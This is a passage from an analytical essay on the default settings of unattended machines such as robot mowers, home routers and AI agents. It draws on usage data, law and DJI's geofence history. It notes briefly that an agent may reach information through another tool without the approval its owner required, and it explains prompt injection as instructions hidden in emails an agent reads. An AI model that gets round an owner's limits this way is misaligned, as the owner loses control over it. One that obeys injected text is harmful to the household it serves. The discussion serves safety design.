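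An owner's situation partly resembles both conditions. On the day the mower arrives, the owner wants to see it move and taps through the setup screens. After that, the owner has years to reconsider every setting. Whether owners reconsider a setting probably depends on whether anything draws their attention to it, and a laboratory study of a single decision cannot test that.

### How long the effect lasts

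Pensions provide the best long-run evidence, and it is less encouraging than the early studies. Many American employers now enrol new staff in a retirement plan unless they opt out, and some also raise the contribution every year by default. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced one or both policies between 2005 and 2011. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

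A projection from first-year contributions, assuming that 85% of employees accept the yearly rises, would suggest that the policies increased saving by 2.6% of income. When the researchers tracked what people did over time, they found an increase of 0.6%. Part of the shortfall is specific to pensions. Many employees left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and people who changed jobs withdrew 42% of their balances in cash.

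Other findings about automatic enrolment apply more widely. Employees who weren't enrolled automatically gradually raised their own contributions and caught up with those who were. The same could happen with a mower's night-time curfew if owners who start without one add it after finding an injured hedgehog. The share of owners who have a safe setting therefore overstates the default's effect. Employees who changed jobs also started again at the lowest contribution rate, much as a household that replaces its mower starts again with the new maker's default settings.

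Employees were least likely to keep the yearly rises. In 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first rise, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that the rises may have been more noticeable to employees in their own sample, though they could not test this. The explanation seems plausible, because enrolment happens once and is then easy to forget, while each rise takes more of people's pay and gives them a new occasion to object.

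When two Swiss electricity suppliers made renewable power the default and let customers opt out, most customers kept it. One supplier made the change in 2009 and the other in 2016, and together they served about 234,000 households and 9,000 businesses. According to the University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change*, the share of households on the conventional tariff fell from 97% to 15% at one supplier and from almost 99% to 11% at the other. In the sixth year, 80% of the first supplier's households and 71% of its small and medium-sized businesses were still on the green tariff. The business figure is some evidence that people running a business also keep the defaults they are given.

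The green tariff cost slightly more, but BBC News' *Climate change* reports that most large companies stayed on it, paying around $2,300 extra a year. The researchers compared customers before and after the switch and had no group that kept the old default, but a change this large and sudden is hard to explain by anything other than the new default.

Generalising from this to every environmental nudge would be a mistake. After correcting for publication bias, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion in the title of their paper, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. Green electricity is an unusually easy default to live with because the lights work as before, nobody in the house has to do anything differently, and the only change is a slightly higher bill.

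### What router owners leave alone

A home router is closer to a mower or an agent, since it runs all day in a household with no technical staff. ISPreview's *Survey Claims Half of UK Broadband Users Leave Routers Open to Cyberattack* (2025) reports on a survey of 3,242 UK internet users, which the comparison site Broadband Genie commissioned with help from the security company McAfee. Some 47% had never changed any of their router's settings, 69% had never changed the wifi password, and more than 80% still had the original administrator login. The share who had never changed a setting rose to 62% among people aged 65 and over.

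Of those who had left the settings alone, 73% said their main reason was that they did not see why they would need to change them, as one would expect when a setting causes its owner no trouble. Another 22% said they did not know how. The first figure had been 75% a year earlier, so another year of security advice had made little difference.

The survey is better evidence that owners neglect their settings than that their routers are unsafe. Broadband Genie's estimate that 12.7 million UK routers were vulnerable assumes that a router with unchanged settings is unsafe. But most routers now come with a randomly generated password, and UK rules ban easily guessed ones, so an owner who changes the password could easily choose a weaker one. ISPreview advised readers to treat the survey with considerable skepticism. The answers also depend on people's memory of menus they may have opened once,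 years ago. And owners are not always responsible when a device has its factory settings, since updates to Yarbo robots restored the factory password.

More than half of the respondents had changed at least one setting. One reader commented under the article that it was easier to give a new router the old one's name and password than to reconnect every device in the house. A single comment proves little, but this owner changed the factory settings on the first day because keeping them would have meant more work.

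### What users of a coding agent switch off

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes and runs software on its user's computer, asked for approval before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

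The rise was gradual, which fits Anthropic's explanation that trust builds with use. The company adds that some people may simply have been adjusting the product to suit themselves. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting ones in the data.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between two user messages. Anthropic concludes that people were moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is probably partly true, but many of the interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development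 but barely exist anywhere else* gave less weight to the same figures, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Relying on the owner to interrupt the agent instead of approving its actions is a bad trade for unattended operation. A programmer who gives up approvals can still watch the screen and stop the agent, but a family whose agent sorts email overnight cannot, because everyone is asleep.

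Harder work also received less supervision. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The figures rely on Claude's estimates of complexity and human involvement, and they may leave out reviews that people did later, where Anthropic could not see them.

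Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had either run the agent in a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts already off. The 62% includes people who did so only once, perhaps for a harmless command, so it does not mean that most users had abandoned approvals. The 25% better measures how much work began without prompts, although frequent users count more heavily in it.

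About half of the active users of the command-line version had also created a standing rule that let certain commands run without approval, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A narrow rule might permit only one routine test, but 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python. Allowing Python is nearly as broad as allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a direct command can. A user who only wanted to stop approving test runs could therefore remove the check on almost everything.

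Anthropic published these figures to justify a new default, so it had an interest in presenting the old prompts as a failure. But the counts of changed settings are fairly simple facts about its own product, and they agree with what the company reported in February, before it announced the change.

### Quiet settings and obstructive ones

Set side by side, these cases suggest that people keep a default for as long as it stays out of their way.

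| Default | When people notice it | How many kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Green electricity, households | When a slightly higher bill arrives | 80% in the sixth year |
| Router's administrator login | Almost never | More than 80% |
| Yearly rise in pension saving | At each rise, in their pay | 43%, then 36%, then 29% |
| Claude Code's approval prompts | Dozens or hundreds of times a day | 38% had never bypassed or silenced them |

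The groups also differ in skill, but that doesn't seem to fully explain why some keep their defaults and others don't. Users of a coding agent can edit a settings file, while many router owners have never opened the menu. But the employees who refused the pension rises were not technicians, and they refused in large numbers once the default affected their pay. Clicking "don't ask again" takes no skill either, and a prompt with that button shows users how to turn it off every time it appears.

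None of these studies followed owners of mowers or farm machines, so applying their findings to those owners is an inference. Most owners will probably keep a setting that parks the mower from sunset to sunrise, since they are indoors then and the grass still gets cut. An obstacle sensor that stops the mower at every clump of clover is more like an approval prompt, because the owner has to walk out and restart the mower each time. After a few such trips, the owner may well try to turn the sensor off, and if the app offers only "on" and "off", the mower will no longer detect children either.

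Turning off a safeguard entirely does the most harm where dangerous cases are rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample of agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 2,880 actions in a night would take about 23 that its owner could not undo. An owner who turns off every prompt to avoid the other 2,857 also loses protection on those 23. The number could be much higher for an agent that sends messages, since nearly half of the sampled actions were software work. Keeping the prompts might not have protected the owner either, since Claude Code users approved 97% of their permission prompts and most testers in a controlled study approved a plainly dangerous command.

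Owners' tendency to keep settings also works against safety. They leave a default alone if it doesn't bother them, whether it is good or bad, so a remote-access feature that nobody notices will stay on as long as a night-time curfew would. Changes that owners make themselves last for the same reason. Once someone switches off a prompt, it no longer bothers anyone, so the household has little reason to revisit the choice.

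When Anthropic replaced its approval prompts with an automated checker, users' earlier choices affected who got it. The checker, which blocks risky actions and allows the rest, became the default for new sessions for individuals and small teams from 14 August 2026. Users who had never chosen a setting got it automatically. Those who had chosen a different one might see a single message offering the switch, and Anthropic changed nothing for users who had locked their choice. Someone who had turned off all approvals in the spring, out of irritation with the old prompts, could therefore keep working without either the prompts or the checker.

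## Choosing the settings a product ships with

Owners tend to keep a default that doesn't inconvenience them, so the maker's defaults largely determine how its products run. A maker can choose each default by comparing the expected losses of the possible settings. A setting's expected loss is the harm it could lead to multiplied by the chance of that harm, summed over all owners.

### Estimating the loss

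The procedure has five steps:

1. List every setting that changes how much harm the product can do. Include features that owners can't change, such as Yarbo's original remote tunnel.
2. For each possible value, estimate how often harm would occur and how bad it would be.
3. Estimate how many owners would leave each value alone if the product shipped with it.
4. Choose the value with the lower expected loss.
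5. Ask whether that value obstructs normal use so much that owners will switch it off. If so, repeat step 3 with a lower figure or look for a milder value.

For example, suppose a mower has a 2% chance of injuring an animal each year if it is allowed to run at night, and a 0.2% chance if it isn't. Suppose also that 80% of owners keep whichever setting the mower ships with. Nobody has measured the real figures.

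If 1,000 mowers ship with night mowing off, the 800 owners who leave it off have 1.6 incidents a year and the 200 who turn it on have 4, for a total of 5.6. If the mowers ship with night mowing on, the 800 who leave it on have 16 incidents a year and the 200 who turn it off have 0.4, for a total of 16.4, which is 10.8 more than when it ships off.

Now suppose that the ban annoys people and only 30% keep it. The total with the ban rises to 14.6 incidents. If night mowing shipped switched on and 80% of owners left it on, the total would be 16.4, so the ban would prevent only 1.8 incidents. The share of owners who would leave night mowing on has to be estimated separately from the share who keep the ban. Using 30% for both gives 7.4 incidents with night mowing switched on, which makes the dangerous default look safer, but it assumes that 70% of owners would go into the menus to turn off something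 that wasn't bothering them.

| Owners who keep the ban | Owners who keep night mowing on | Incidents, ban by default | Incidents, night mowing by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 5.6 | 16.4 |
| 30% | 80% | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| 30% | 70% | 14.6 | 14.6 |

In the last row, owners know what they want and set it themselves, so 30% end up with night mowing off whichever default the product ships with.

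If s is the share of owners who end up with night mowing off, 1,000 owners have 20 − 18s incidents a year. A shift of 27 percentage points, the average effect that Jachimowicz and colleagues found, would prevent about 4.9 of them. When one of two values is clearly safer, a maker doesn't need a precise estimate to choose the default, because the safer default is better if it moves any owners toward the safer value.

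Precision matters more when comparing a strict setting with a milder one. Suppose the maker extends the ban to late afternoon, which halves the remaining risk to 0.1%. If only 30% of owners keep the longer ban because the lawn never gets finished, and the rest allow mowing all night, the total is 14.3 incidents. The total for the shorter ban, which 80% keep, is 5.6.

### Eight settings to decide

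Giving every device a unique password is the easiest choice, because owners rarely notice it and it avoids Yarbo's mistake of using the same password across devices. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) advises people to change default credentials, but Yarbo's next update would have undone the change. Unique passwords add a little work in the factory, and an owner who loses the password label may have to reset the machine.

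Security updates should install themselves by default, since few households will look for them. But a faulty update could reach every garden overnight, and a fix could also change how the machine behaves. A maker can reduce these risks by separating security fixes from new features, trying each update on a few machines first, and installing it only while the machine is parked. The smallholder also needs a way to postpone an update during the harvest.

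The maker's remote access should stay off until the owner grants it, then turn off automatically after, say, 24 hours. An engineer can still diagnose a fault, but an intruder who steals the company's credentials can reach only the machines whose owners have granted access in the past day. This makes support slower. If the owner's app fails, they can't use it to grant access, so the machine also needs a physical button for this.

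A daylight schedule makes up for sensors that miss small animals. According to the University of Oxford's *Researchers develop hedgehog safety test for robotic lawnmowers*, researchers stopped a bladeless mower 50 centimetres from each of 50 live hedgehogs. Some ran away, but others stood rigid and partly curled up, or sniffed the machine, so owners can't count on hedgehogs to escape.

But children are also outside in daylight, and an injured child is far worse than an injured hedgehog, so the maker needs to weight injuries by severity as well as count them. If the maker treats one injured child as equal to 1,000 injured animals, moving a million mowers from night to day does more harm than good once it injures more than 18 additional children a year. Mowing on weekday mornings, when older children are at school, avoids much of the added risk to children.

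An agent should start with read-only access. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for files, email and other everyday computer work. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* distinguishes read tools, which let an agent see an inbox or a file, from write tools, which let it delete, send or click. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The attack succeeds only if the agent reads untrusted material and can take a harmful action, so removing the write tools makes it much harder.

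Read-only access would also have saved Summer Yue's emails, but a read-only agent can only suggest how to sort the household's inbox. The owner can therefore add one kind of action at a time, starting with easily reversed ones such as archiving. For scheduled tasks, Anthropic similarly recommends starting with summaries and avoiding tasks that make purchases or send messages.

Spending needs two caps, one for purchases and one for the cost of running the agent's model. *Agents Unleashed*, an article about OpenClaw's sudden popularity, reports cost overruns among its users. Companies that host the models may charge for all input and output text. If the cap is €20 a day and the owner checks once a week, the loss between checks can't exceed €140. A cap that is too low stops useful tasks halfway, and an irritated owner may then set it too high to protect anyone.

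By default, an agent should not take instructions from strangers or write to them. A family would lose little from this restriction, but the smallholder sells wine to people she has never met, so blocking all strangers would make the agent useless for handling orders. The agent could instead draft replies to new customers for her to send.

Products should keep logs by default and write them in ordinary sentences, such as "The mower crossed the hedge line twice this week and came back." A household is more likely to read three such lines a week than a file of coordinates. Logs also create a privacy risk. OpenClaw, for example, stores session transcripts on disk, where any program or person with access to the files can read them. A maker can reduce this risk by deleting the details after a few weeks and keeping only the summaries.

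### Keeping exceptions small

Whatever the default, some owners will have good reasons to make an exception. How much protection they lose depends on how long the exception lasts and how much it covers.

In the first version of the mowing example, the 200 owners who turn off the ban account for 4 of the 5.6 incidents. Suppose instead that each override expires after a week, and these owners renew it often enough to allow night mowing for a tenth of the season. Each one's yearly risk falls from 2% to 0.38%, and the total for all 1,000 owners falls to about 2.4 incidents. An override that expired every hour would be a nuisance, so an override should last only as long as the reason for it. A heatwave might justify two weeks of night mowing, while an agent may need wider access for only one task. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a command that lifts approvals for the current session only.

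A narrow exception also leaves more protection than a switch that turns everything off. An owner whose mower keeps stopping at a clump of clover should be able to mark that spot without turning off obstacle detection across the lawn. OpenClaw lets an owner allow Python to run only one named file, which avoids the problem that arose when Claude Code users allowed all of Python. But an older rule that allows the whole program cancels this restriction, and few households will write rules for single files by hand. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a simpler version in which each connected account can have its own setting, so a family could give the agent more freedom in one email account than in another.

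Exceptions can also make a loose setting stricter. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, an owner can set a tool, such as one that sends email, to "Always ask". Claude should then ask before each use, even in a mode that skips other approvals. Choosing "Always allow" later, even on a phone, overrides that setting. Claude may also be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking.

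Updates must not undo an owner's safer choice, as Yarbo's did with passwords. Anthropic handles this better, promising in *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* that people who have already picked an approval mode will keep it when the default changes. But as with Claude Code, this preserves careless choices too. A better rule is that an update never loosens a setting by itself, and that the maker offers any new, safer default once to owners who have a looser setting.

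### What three personal agents ship with

OpenClaw strictly limits who can reach the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the software normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and setup creates an access token. A stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores that person until the owner approves them.

OpenClaw is much more permissive about what the agent can do. By default, the agent can run commands on the owner's computer without asking, which the project describes as intentional. The sandbox, an isolated area that would limit damage, is off unless the owner turns it on. A newer overview, also titled OpenClaw's *Security*, calls the defaults conservative. That is fair for access from outside, except in the container versions, which are exposed to the network by default. But the defaults for commands are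 not conservative, nor are those for messages, which an agent with the messaging tool can send across all the owner's connected chat services. OpenClaw's earlier advice to "start with the smallest access that still works" is sounder than its default.

Claude Cowork runs its commands on Anthropic's servers and can open only the folders the owner has connected, unless the owner lets it control the screen. In its automatic mode, which is becoming the default on personal plans, an automated checker like Claude Code's reviews most actions. OpenAI's equivalent product relies more on the owner. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires supervision on certain sites.

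| | OpenClaw | Claude Cowork | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions | Runs commands without asking | An automated checker reviews most actions | May ask for approval first |
| Serious actions | No additional prompt for commands | Asks before permanently deleting files | Asks before high-impact actions |
| Main weakness when unattended | A harmful command runs at once | The checker can miss risky actions, and the deletion prompt doesn't cover screen control | Some sites require the owner to watch |

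Cowork's defaults fit the family's overnight email best of the three, because the checker runs while everyone is asleep. The household should still set the tool that sends messages to "Always ask". Some tasks may then wait until morning or finish without using that tool.

Anthropic also removes some choices from the owner. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits the browser agent from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting anything, even if the owner permits it.

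Businesses often get stricter defaults than households. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, most new tasks start in a mode that asks a person to approve actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* describes a default of "Always ask" for write actions. This is partly sensible, since a company is more likely to have someone available to answer, but it leaves households more dependent on automated checks.

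### What the law requires

The UK has banned universal default passwords since 29 April 2024. The UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) regulations require each product to have its own password or let the user define one. The maker can't number passwords in sequence, such as "password1" and "password2", or base them on public information. It can base a password on a serial number only by using an accepted cryptographic method.

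The ban applies once a product has left its factory state, so a shared password that works only until setup is still legal. Because the regulations don't count cryptographic keys as passwords, a maker could put the same key in every robot and still comply. Desktop computers are exempt, so an agent someone downloads onto one probably falls outside the rules.

Makers must also publish how long they will supply security updates, and they can't shorten that period later. They must publish a contact for security reports. Andreas Makris could not find one at Yarbo.

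The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software, and requires makers to ship products with a "secure by default configuration" and a way to reset them to their original state. Where applicable, automatic security updates must be on by default, and owners must have an easy way to turn them off or postpone them. Products must also record relevant internal activity unless the user opts out. Makers must supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

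These duties apply from 11 December 2027 and cover products sold before then only if the maker substantially modifies them afterwards. A household that buys a badly configured mower in November 2027 may therefore never benefit. Makers also have little time to prepare, because some of the technical standards are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

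The EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and apply to products already on the market. Makers have 24 hours to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026).

Both laws concern cybersecurity, so they offer little protection against harm from a product that works as designed. Neither sets a rule for night mowing, and a maker that meets the UK's password rules could still sell an agent that deletes email without asking.

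### The objection that strict defaults are paternalistic

OpenClaw defends its permissive default on the grounds of owner freedom. Its *Safer Than YOLO* introduces an optional mode in which a second model reviews commands that the owner's rules don't already allow and passes doubtful ones to a person. OpenClaw is not making this mode the default for now, on the principle that it should "protect people without taking away operator choice". Many of its users are hobbyists who bought a separate computer for the agent, and they may reasonably feel that the risk is theirs to take. Strict defaults can also be so tiresome that people disable every safeguard.

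The point about usability is right, which is why the procedure has a fifth step. The point about freedom is weaker, because a default the owner can change takes no choice away. The maker has to ship some value, and a permissive one is just as much a decision on the owner's behalf. Strict defaults don't necessarily create more work either. In the first mowing example, 200 of the 1,000 owners change the setting whichever default the maker chooses.

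The objection is stronger against outright prohibitions, such as the ban on purchases in Anthropic's browser agent. Even an experienced owner who sets a low spending cap can't use it to buy train tickets. A maker needs a stronger reason for such a ban than for a default. Harm to other people is usually the best reason, because an owner who can accept the risk of losing their own files can't accept the risk of a blade injury on behalf of a neighbour's child.

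## Setting boundaries in space and in software

A default that the owner can change is too weak where a mistake would hurt someone else. A mower that must stay off the pavement and an agent that must not write to strangers both need limits they cannot cross. Those limits have to work even when the mower cannot determine its position or the agent's model has lost or misread its instructions.

### How a machine finds the line

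The oldest method for robot mowers is a wire that the owner buries or pegs around the lawn. The charging station sends a weak signal through the wire, and coils in the mower pick up the resulting magnetic field. The field's direction reverses across the wire, so the mower can detect which side it is on. If a spade cuts the wire, the signal disappears everywhere and the mower stops, which is inconvenient but safe. The drawback is that the owner has to dig up or unpeg the wire to move the boundary.

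A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. On its own, it is often wrong by a few metres, which is too much to keep a machine out of a flower bed, so these machines also use correction signals. A base station at a known point measures the satellite error there and transmits it to the machine. This can reduce the machine's position error to two or three centimetres. The error grows to decimetres or metres when trees and walls block or reflect satellite signals, or when the correction link drops out. The receiver estimates its own error, but reflected signals can make that estimate too low.

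Cameras detect the edge of the grass or compare the view with stored images of the garden. They work less well in the dark, in low sun, with a dirty lens, or when fallen leaves cover the edge. Between landmarks, the machine may estimate its position by counting wheel turns, but this estimate drifts because wheels slip on wet grass. Many products combine methods so that if one fails, another can take over.

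Europe's safety standard for robot mowers allows the boundary to be set by either a wire or a stored map. Under CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), an amendment from the European standards body for electrical goods, a mower working by itself may cross its boundary by no more than its own length. If it loses a signal it needs to recognise the working area, it may travel at most one more metre and must stop its blades within five seconds. A mower moving at 0.5 metres per second covers a metre in two seconds, so it has to stop moving well before its blades must stop. Both limits may double if an electronic component fails.

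An owner should not draw the line at the edge of a pond, because the standard lets a mower run up to its own length past the line, which is 70 centimetres for a mower 70 centimetres long. The rule about lost signals also leaves a gap, since a mower under a tree may still receive satellite signals but calculate its position wrongly by a metre. It can then exceed the one-length limit without detecting the error. The maker needs a rule for uncertain positions as well as missing signals.

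### How far inside the edge to stop

Suppose a machine heads straight for the edge. Its true position may be closer to the edge than its measured position, by as much as the position error. It keeps going at full speed during its reaction time, which covers speed × reaction time. It then brakes. With steady braking, it takes speed ÷ deceleration seconds to stop and averages half its original speed, so it covers speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration). Finally, part of the machine may stick out beyond the point whose position it measures, which is usually the antenna. The line at which it must react therefore has to lie inside the true edge by at least:

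margin = position error + speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + overhang

The examples below leave out overhang. Both the mower and the tractor react in 0.5 seconds. The mower brakes at 1 m/s² and the tractor at 2 m/s².

| Machine | Position error | Reacting | Braking | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mower at 0.5 m/s, good signal | 0.03 m | 0.25 m | 0.125 m | About 0.4 m |
| Mower at 0.5 m/s, poor signal | 1 m | 0.25 m | 0.125 m | About 1.4 m |
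| Tractor at 3 m/s | Add to the total | 1.5 m | 2.25 m | 3.75 m plus error |
| Tractor slowed to 1 m/s | Add to the total | 0.5 m | 0.25 m | 0.75 m plus error |

Drone pilots use a formula with the same structure. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German aviation office, adds several position errors to a reaction distance and a braking distance. A paper on robots that share a space, *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* (2022), uses the same braking term but counts only speed toward the boundary. A mower running parallel to the edge needs almost no braking distance but still needs room for position error.

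Each number in the formula should be close to the worst case. An average error of three centimetres is not enough, because the machine will regularly exceed it. The error also has to include mistakes in the map, since an owner who traces the lawn on an aerial photograph may be half a metre out. Wet grass on a slope reduces braking. If the tractor can slow down at only 1 m/s², its margin before adding error rises from 3.75 to 6 metres.

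Reaction time includes the wait for the next position reading, and it can vary more than a designer expects. In *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022), researchers sent a driverless vehicle towards a virtual stop line 50 times in each of nine set-ups and measured with a tape where it stopped. The target was no more than 30 centimetres past the line. Some set-ups caused large overruns, especially those with a faster vehicle and slower position updates, or with the positioning server running on the vehicle. Blocking the direct path of the radio signals made no difference, although other researchers had found that it did. A maker therefore has to measure stopping distances on the finished machine, with all its software running.

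A fixed margin also has to work with both good and bad signals. On a lawn of 20 by 15 metres, a 0.4-metre margin leaves about 9% of the grass unmown and a 1.4-metre margin leaves about 30%. Few owners would accept 30%, and some would draw the boundary further out to get the grass cut, which removes the protection.

The better solution is to keep the small margin and reduce speed as the position becomes less certain. If the mower's position error grows from 3 to 20 centimetres, about 20 centimetres of margin remain for reacting and braking, so it has to slow to about 0.3 m/s near the edge. Once the error reaches 40 centimetres, no margin remains and no speed is safe near the edge. A machine without a reliable position estimate must stop, or at least stay well away from the edge until the estimate is reliable again.

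*PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), a paper on ground vehicles, describes two controllers. The simpler one repeatedly calculates whether full braking from the current speed and position would stop the vehicle before the boundary. The other both brakes and steers, so the vehicle can turn along the boundary. For a slow mower, the simpler controller is probably enough, and it is easier to test.

### What a geofence cannot detect

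A geofence only compares the machine's position with a stored line, so the mower carries on when a child walks onto the lawn. CENELEC therefore treats obstacle detection as a separate requirement, but the sensors may work by touch. The standard allows a contact force of up to 260 newtons, about the weight of 26 kilograms, for the first half second and 130 newtons after that. A geofence's inability to detect people is one reason to require an empty field before the vineyard machine starts.

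A boundary also does not contain what the machine releases. The vineyard sprayer can stay inside its line while the wind carries the chemical over a neighbour's vegetables. The machine cannot detect when the line is out of date, for example after the owner has dug a pond, so the owner has to redraw the map. This is easy to forget when the mower has run without trouble for a year.

### DJI's no-fly zones

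DJI, which makes the Romo vacuum but is best known for drones, spent more than a decade running the largest trial of geofences on privately owned machines. Drones have a pilot, so the comparison with unattended machines is imperfect, but the trial shows what happens when millions of people use machines with hard limits.

DJI introduced no-fly zones voluntarily in 2013. In January 2015, one of its drones crashed in the grounds of the White House. DJI then announced what it called a mandatory update, which would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of central Washington and add zones around more than 10,000 airports (Kedmey, 2015). That November, it added temporary restrictions, such as those around forest fires, and let verified users unlock some zones themselves with a phone number and a credit card. A US senator had proposed making geofences compulsory, but the bill had stalled, according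 to *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015).

Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that DJI drones previously could not take off inside a restricted zone. A drone that reached the border in flight slowed and hovered. One that got inside landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it only sideways as it descended.

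DJI began replacing its no-fly zones with warnings in January 2024 in the UK and several EU countries, including Germany and France. DJI (2025) announced the same change for the United States from 13 January 2025, with the rest of the EU to follow that month. The no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot must give an extra confirmation but can then continue flying (DroneXL, 2025).

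DJI's most persuasive reason for dropping its no-fly zones was the time that exceptions took. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, might approve a flight near an airport instantly through an automated system, but the pilot still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request. DJI handled more than a million requests in a year, or about 2,700 a day, according to The Independent's *US airports face an increasing collision risk as drone use spikes*. Adam Welsh, the company's head of global policy, said firefighters helping in a neighbouring area were losing "precious minutes or hours" (Videomaker's *DJI explains why it dropped no-fly zones*).

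DJI also acknowledged that its old maps did not always match the FAA's. It argued that regulators hold the operator responsible and had never required geofences. They had instead required Remote ID, a radio signal that works like a number plate. Welsh added that the zones were easy to disable and would never have stopped a determined offender. The security expert Bruce Schneier had predicted such a failure in *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* (2015), comparing the zones to the copy protection on music and films, which people learn to bypass.

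That argument is about deliberate offenders, but much of a geofence's benefit comes from stopping honest mistakes. Brendan Schulman, Welsh's predecessor, wrote of "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to safety. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), which quotes him, points out that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones under 250 grams. Commercial UAV News doubted that Remote ID made enforcement much easier even for heavier drones, because of technical limits and probably low compliance among older models. Remote ID also helps mainly after a violation, when the police are looking for the pilot.

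DJI says the system has always been "an education - not enforcement - tool", but a system that stops a drone from taking off is enforcing a limit. The company reported no evidence of added risk in Europe but gave no figures. It also denied any political motive, although according to heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, it is unclear whether US restrictions on its products played a part.

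### The drone that hit a firefighting aircraft

On 9 January 2025, four days before the US change, a man launched a DJI drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), he flew it at least 2,500 metres, despite an FAA ban on drones in the area, and lost sight of it. The drone hit a firefighting aircraft with two crew on board and made a hole of about three by six inches in the left wing. Officials grounded the aircraft for several days, and repairs cost at least $65,169. A judge later sentenced the man to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and ordered him to pay about $156,000 in restitution and fines (KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025)).

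The crash is better seen as evidence that a hard limit can fail. Hunterbrook presents it as an example of the danger of drones without geofences, but DJI had not yet removed its US zones when it happened. The drone needed an internet connection before the flight to receive new temporary zones, so a likely explanation is that its geofence was working but its map was out of date and did not include the zone around the fire. The public accounts do not establish that this happened.

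### Airspace reports after the change

Reports of drones near US airports have shown no lasting increase since DJI removed the zones. The FAA figures come from The Debrief (2025) and Magill (2026). *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) compares spring with winter, but reports rise every year in warm weather, so the table compares the same seasons across years.

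| Quarter | With no-fly zones | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 327 (2024) | 411 (2025), 320 (2026) |
| April to June | – | 617 (2025), 601 (2026) |
| October to December | 382 (2019) | 304 (2025) |

The number jumped to 411 in early 2025, possibly because of the change, but a year later it was back below its 2024 level. This is weak evidence that warnings work as well as hard limits. The counts do not separate DJI's drones from others, or accidents from deliberate flights, and they include many reported sightings that nobody can confirm. In June 2026, for example, a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. A small rise in accidental violations could easily go unnoticed in such data.

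The zones had not solved the problem either. In 2024, when they were still in force, drones accounted for nearly two-thirds of reported near collisions involving airliners at the 30 busiest US airports, according to an Associated Press analysis in The Independent.

The US now relies on punishment. The FAA can fine pilots up to $75,000 per violation, and since 2026 its policy has required legal action when a flight endangers the public or violates airspace restrictions. Europe may return to prevention. In its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), the European Commission promised to work on better digital maps of restricted zones and to assess geofences that could keep pilots from entering sensitive areas by accident.

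### Choosing between hard limits and warnings

Unattended machines need a hard limit because a warning works only if somebody reads it in time. A drone pilot holding a controller can turn back when warned, but a mower may approach the pavement while the family is at work. DJI's main principle, that the operator should stay in control, therefore does not suit unattended machines. Warnings are still useful during setup, for instance when an owner draws a boundary that crosses a public path.

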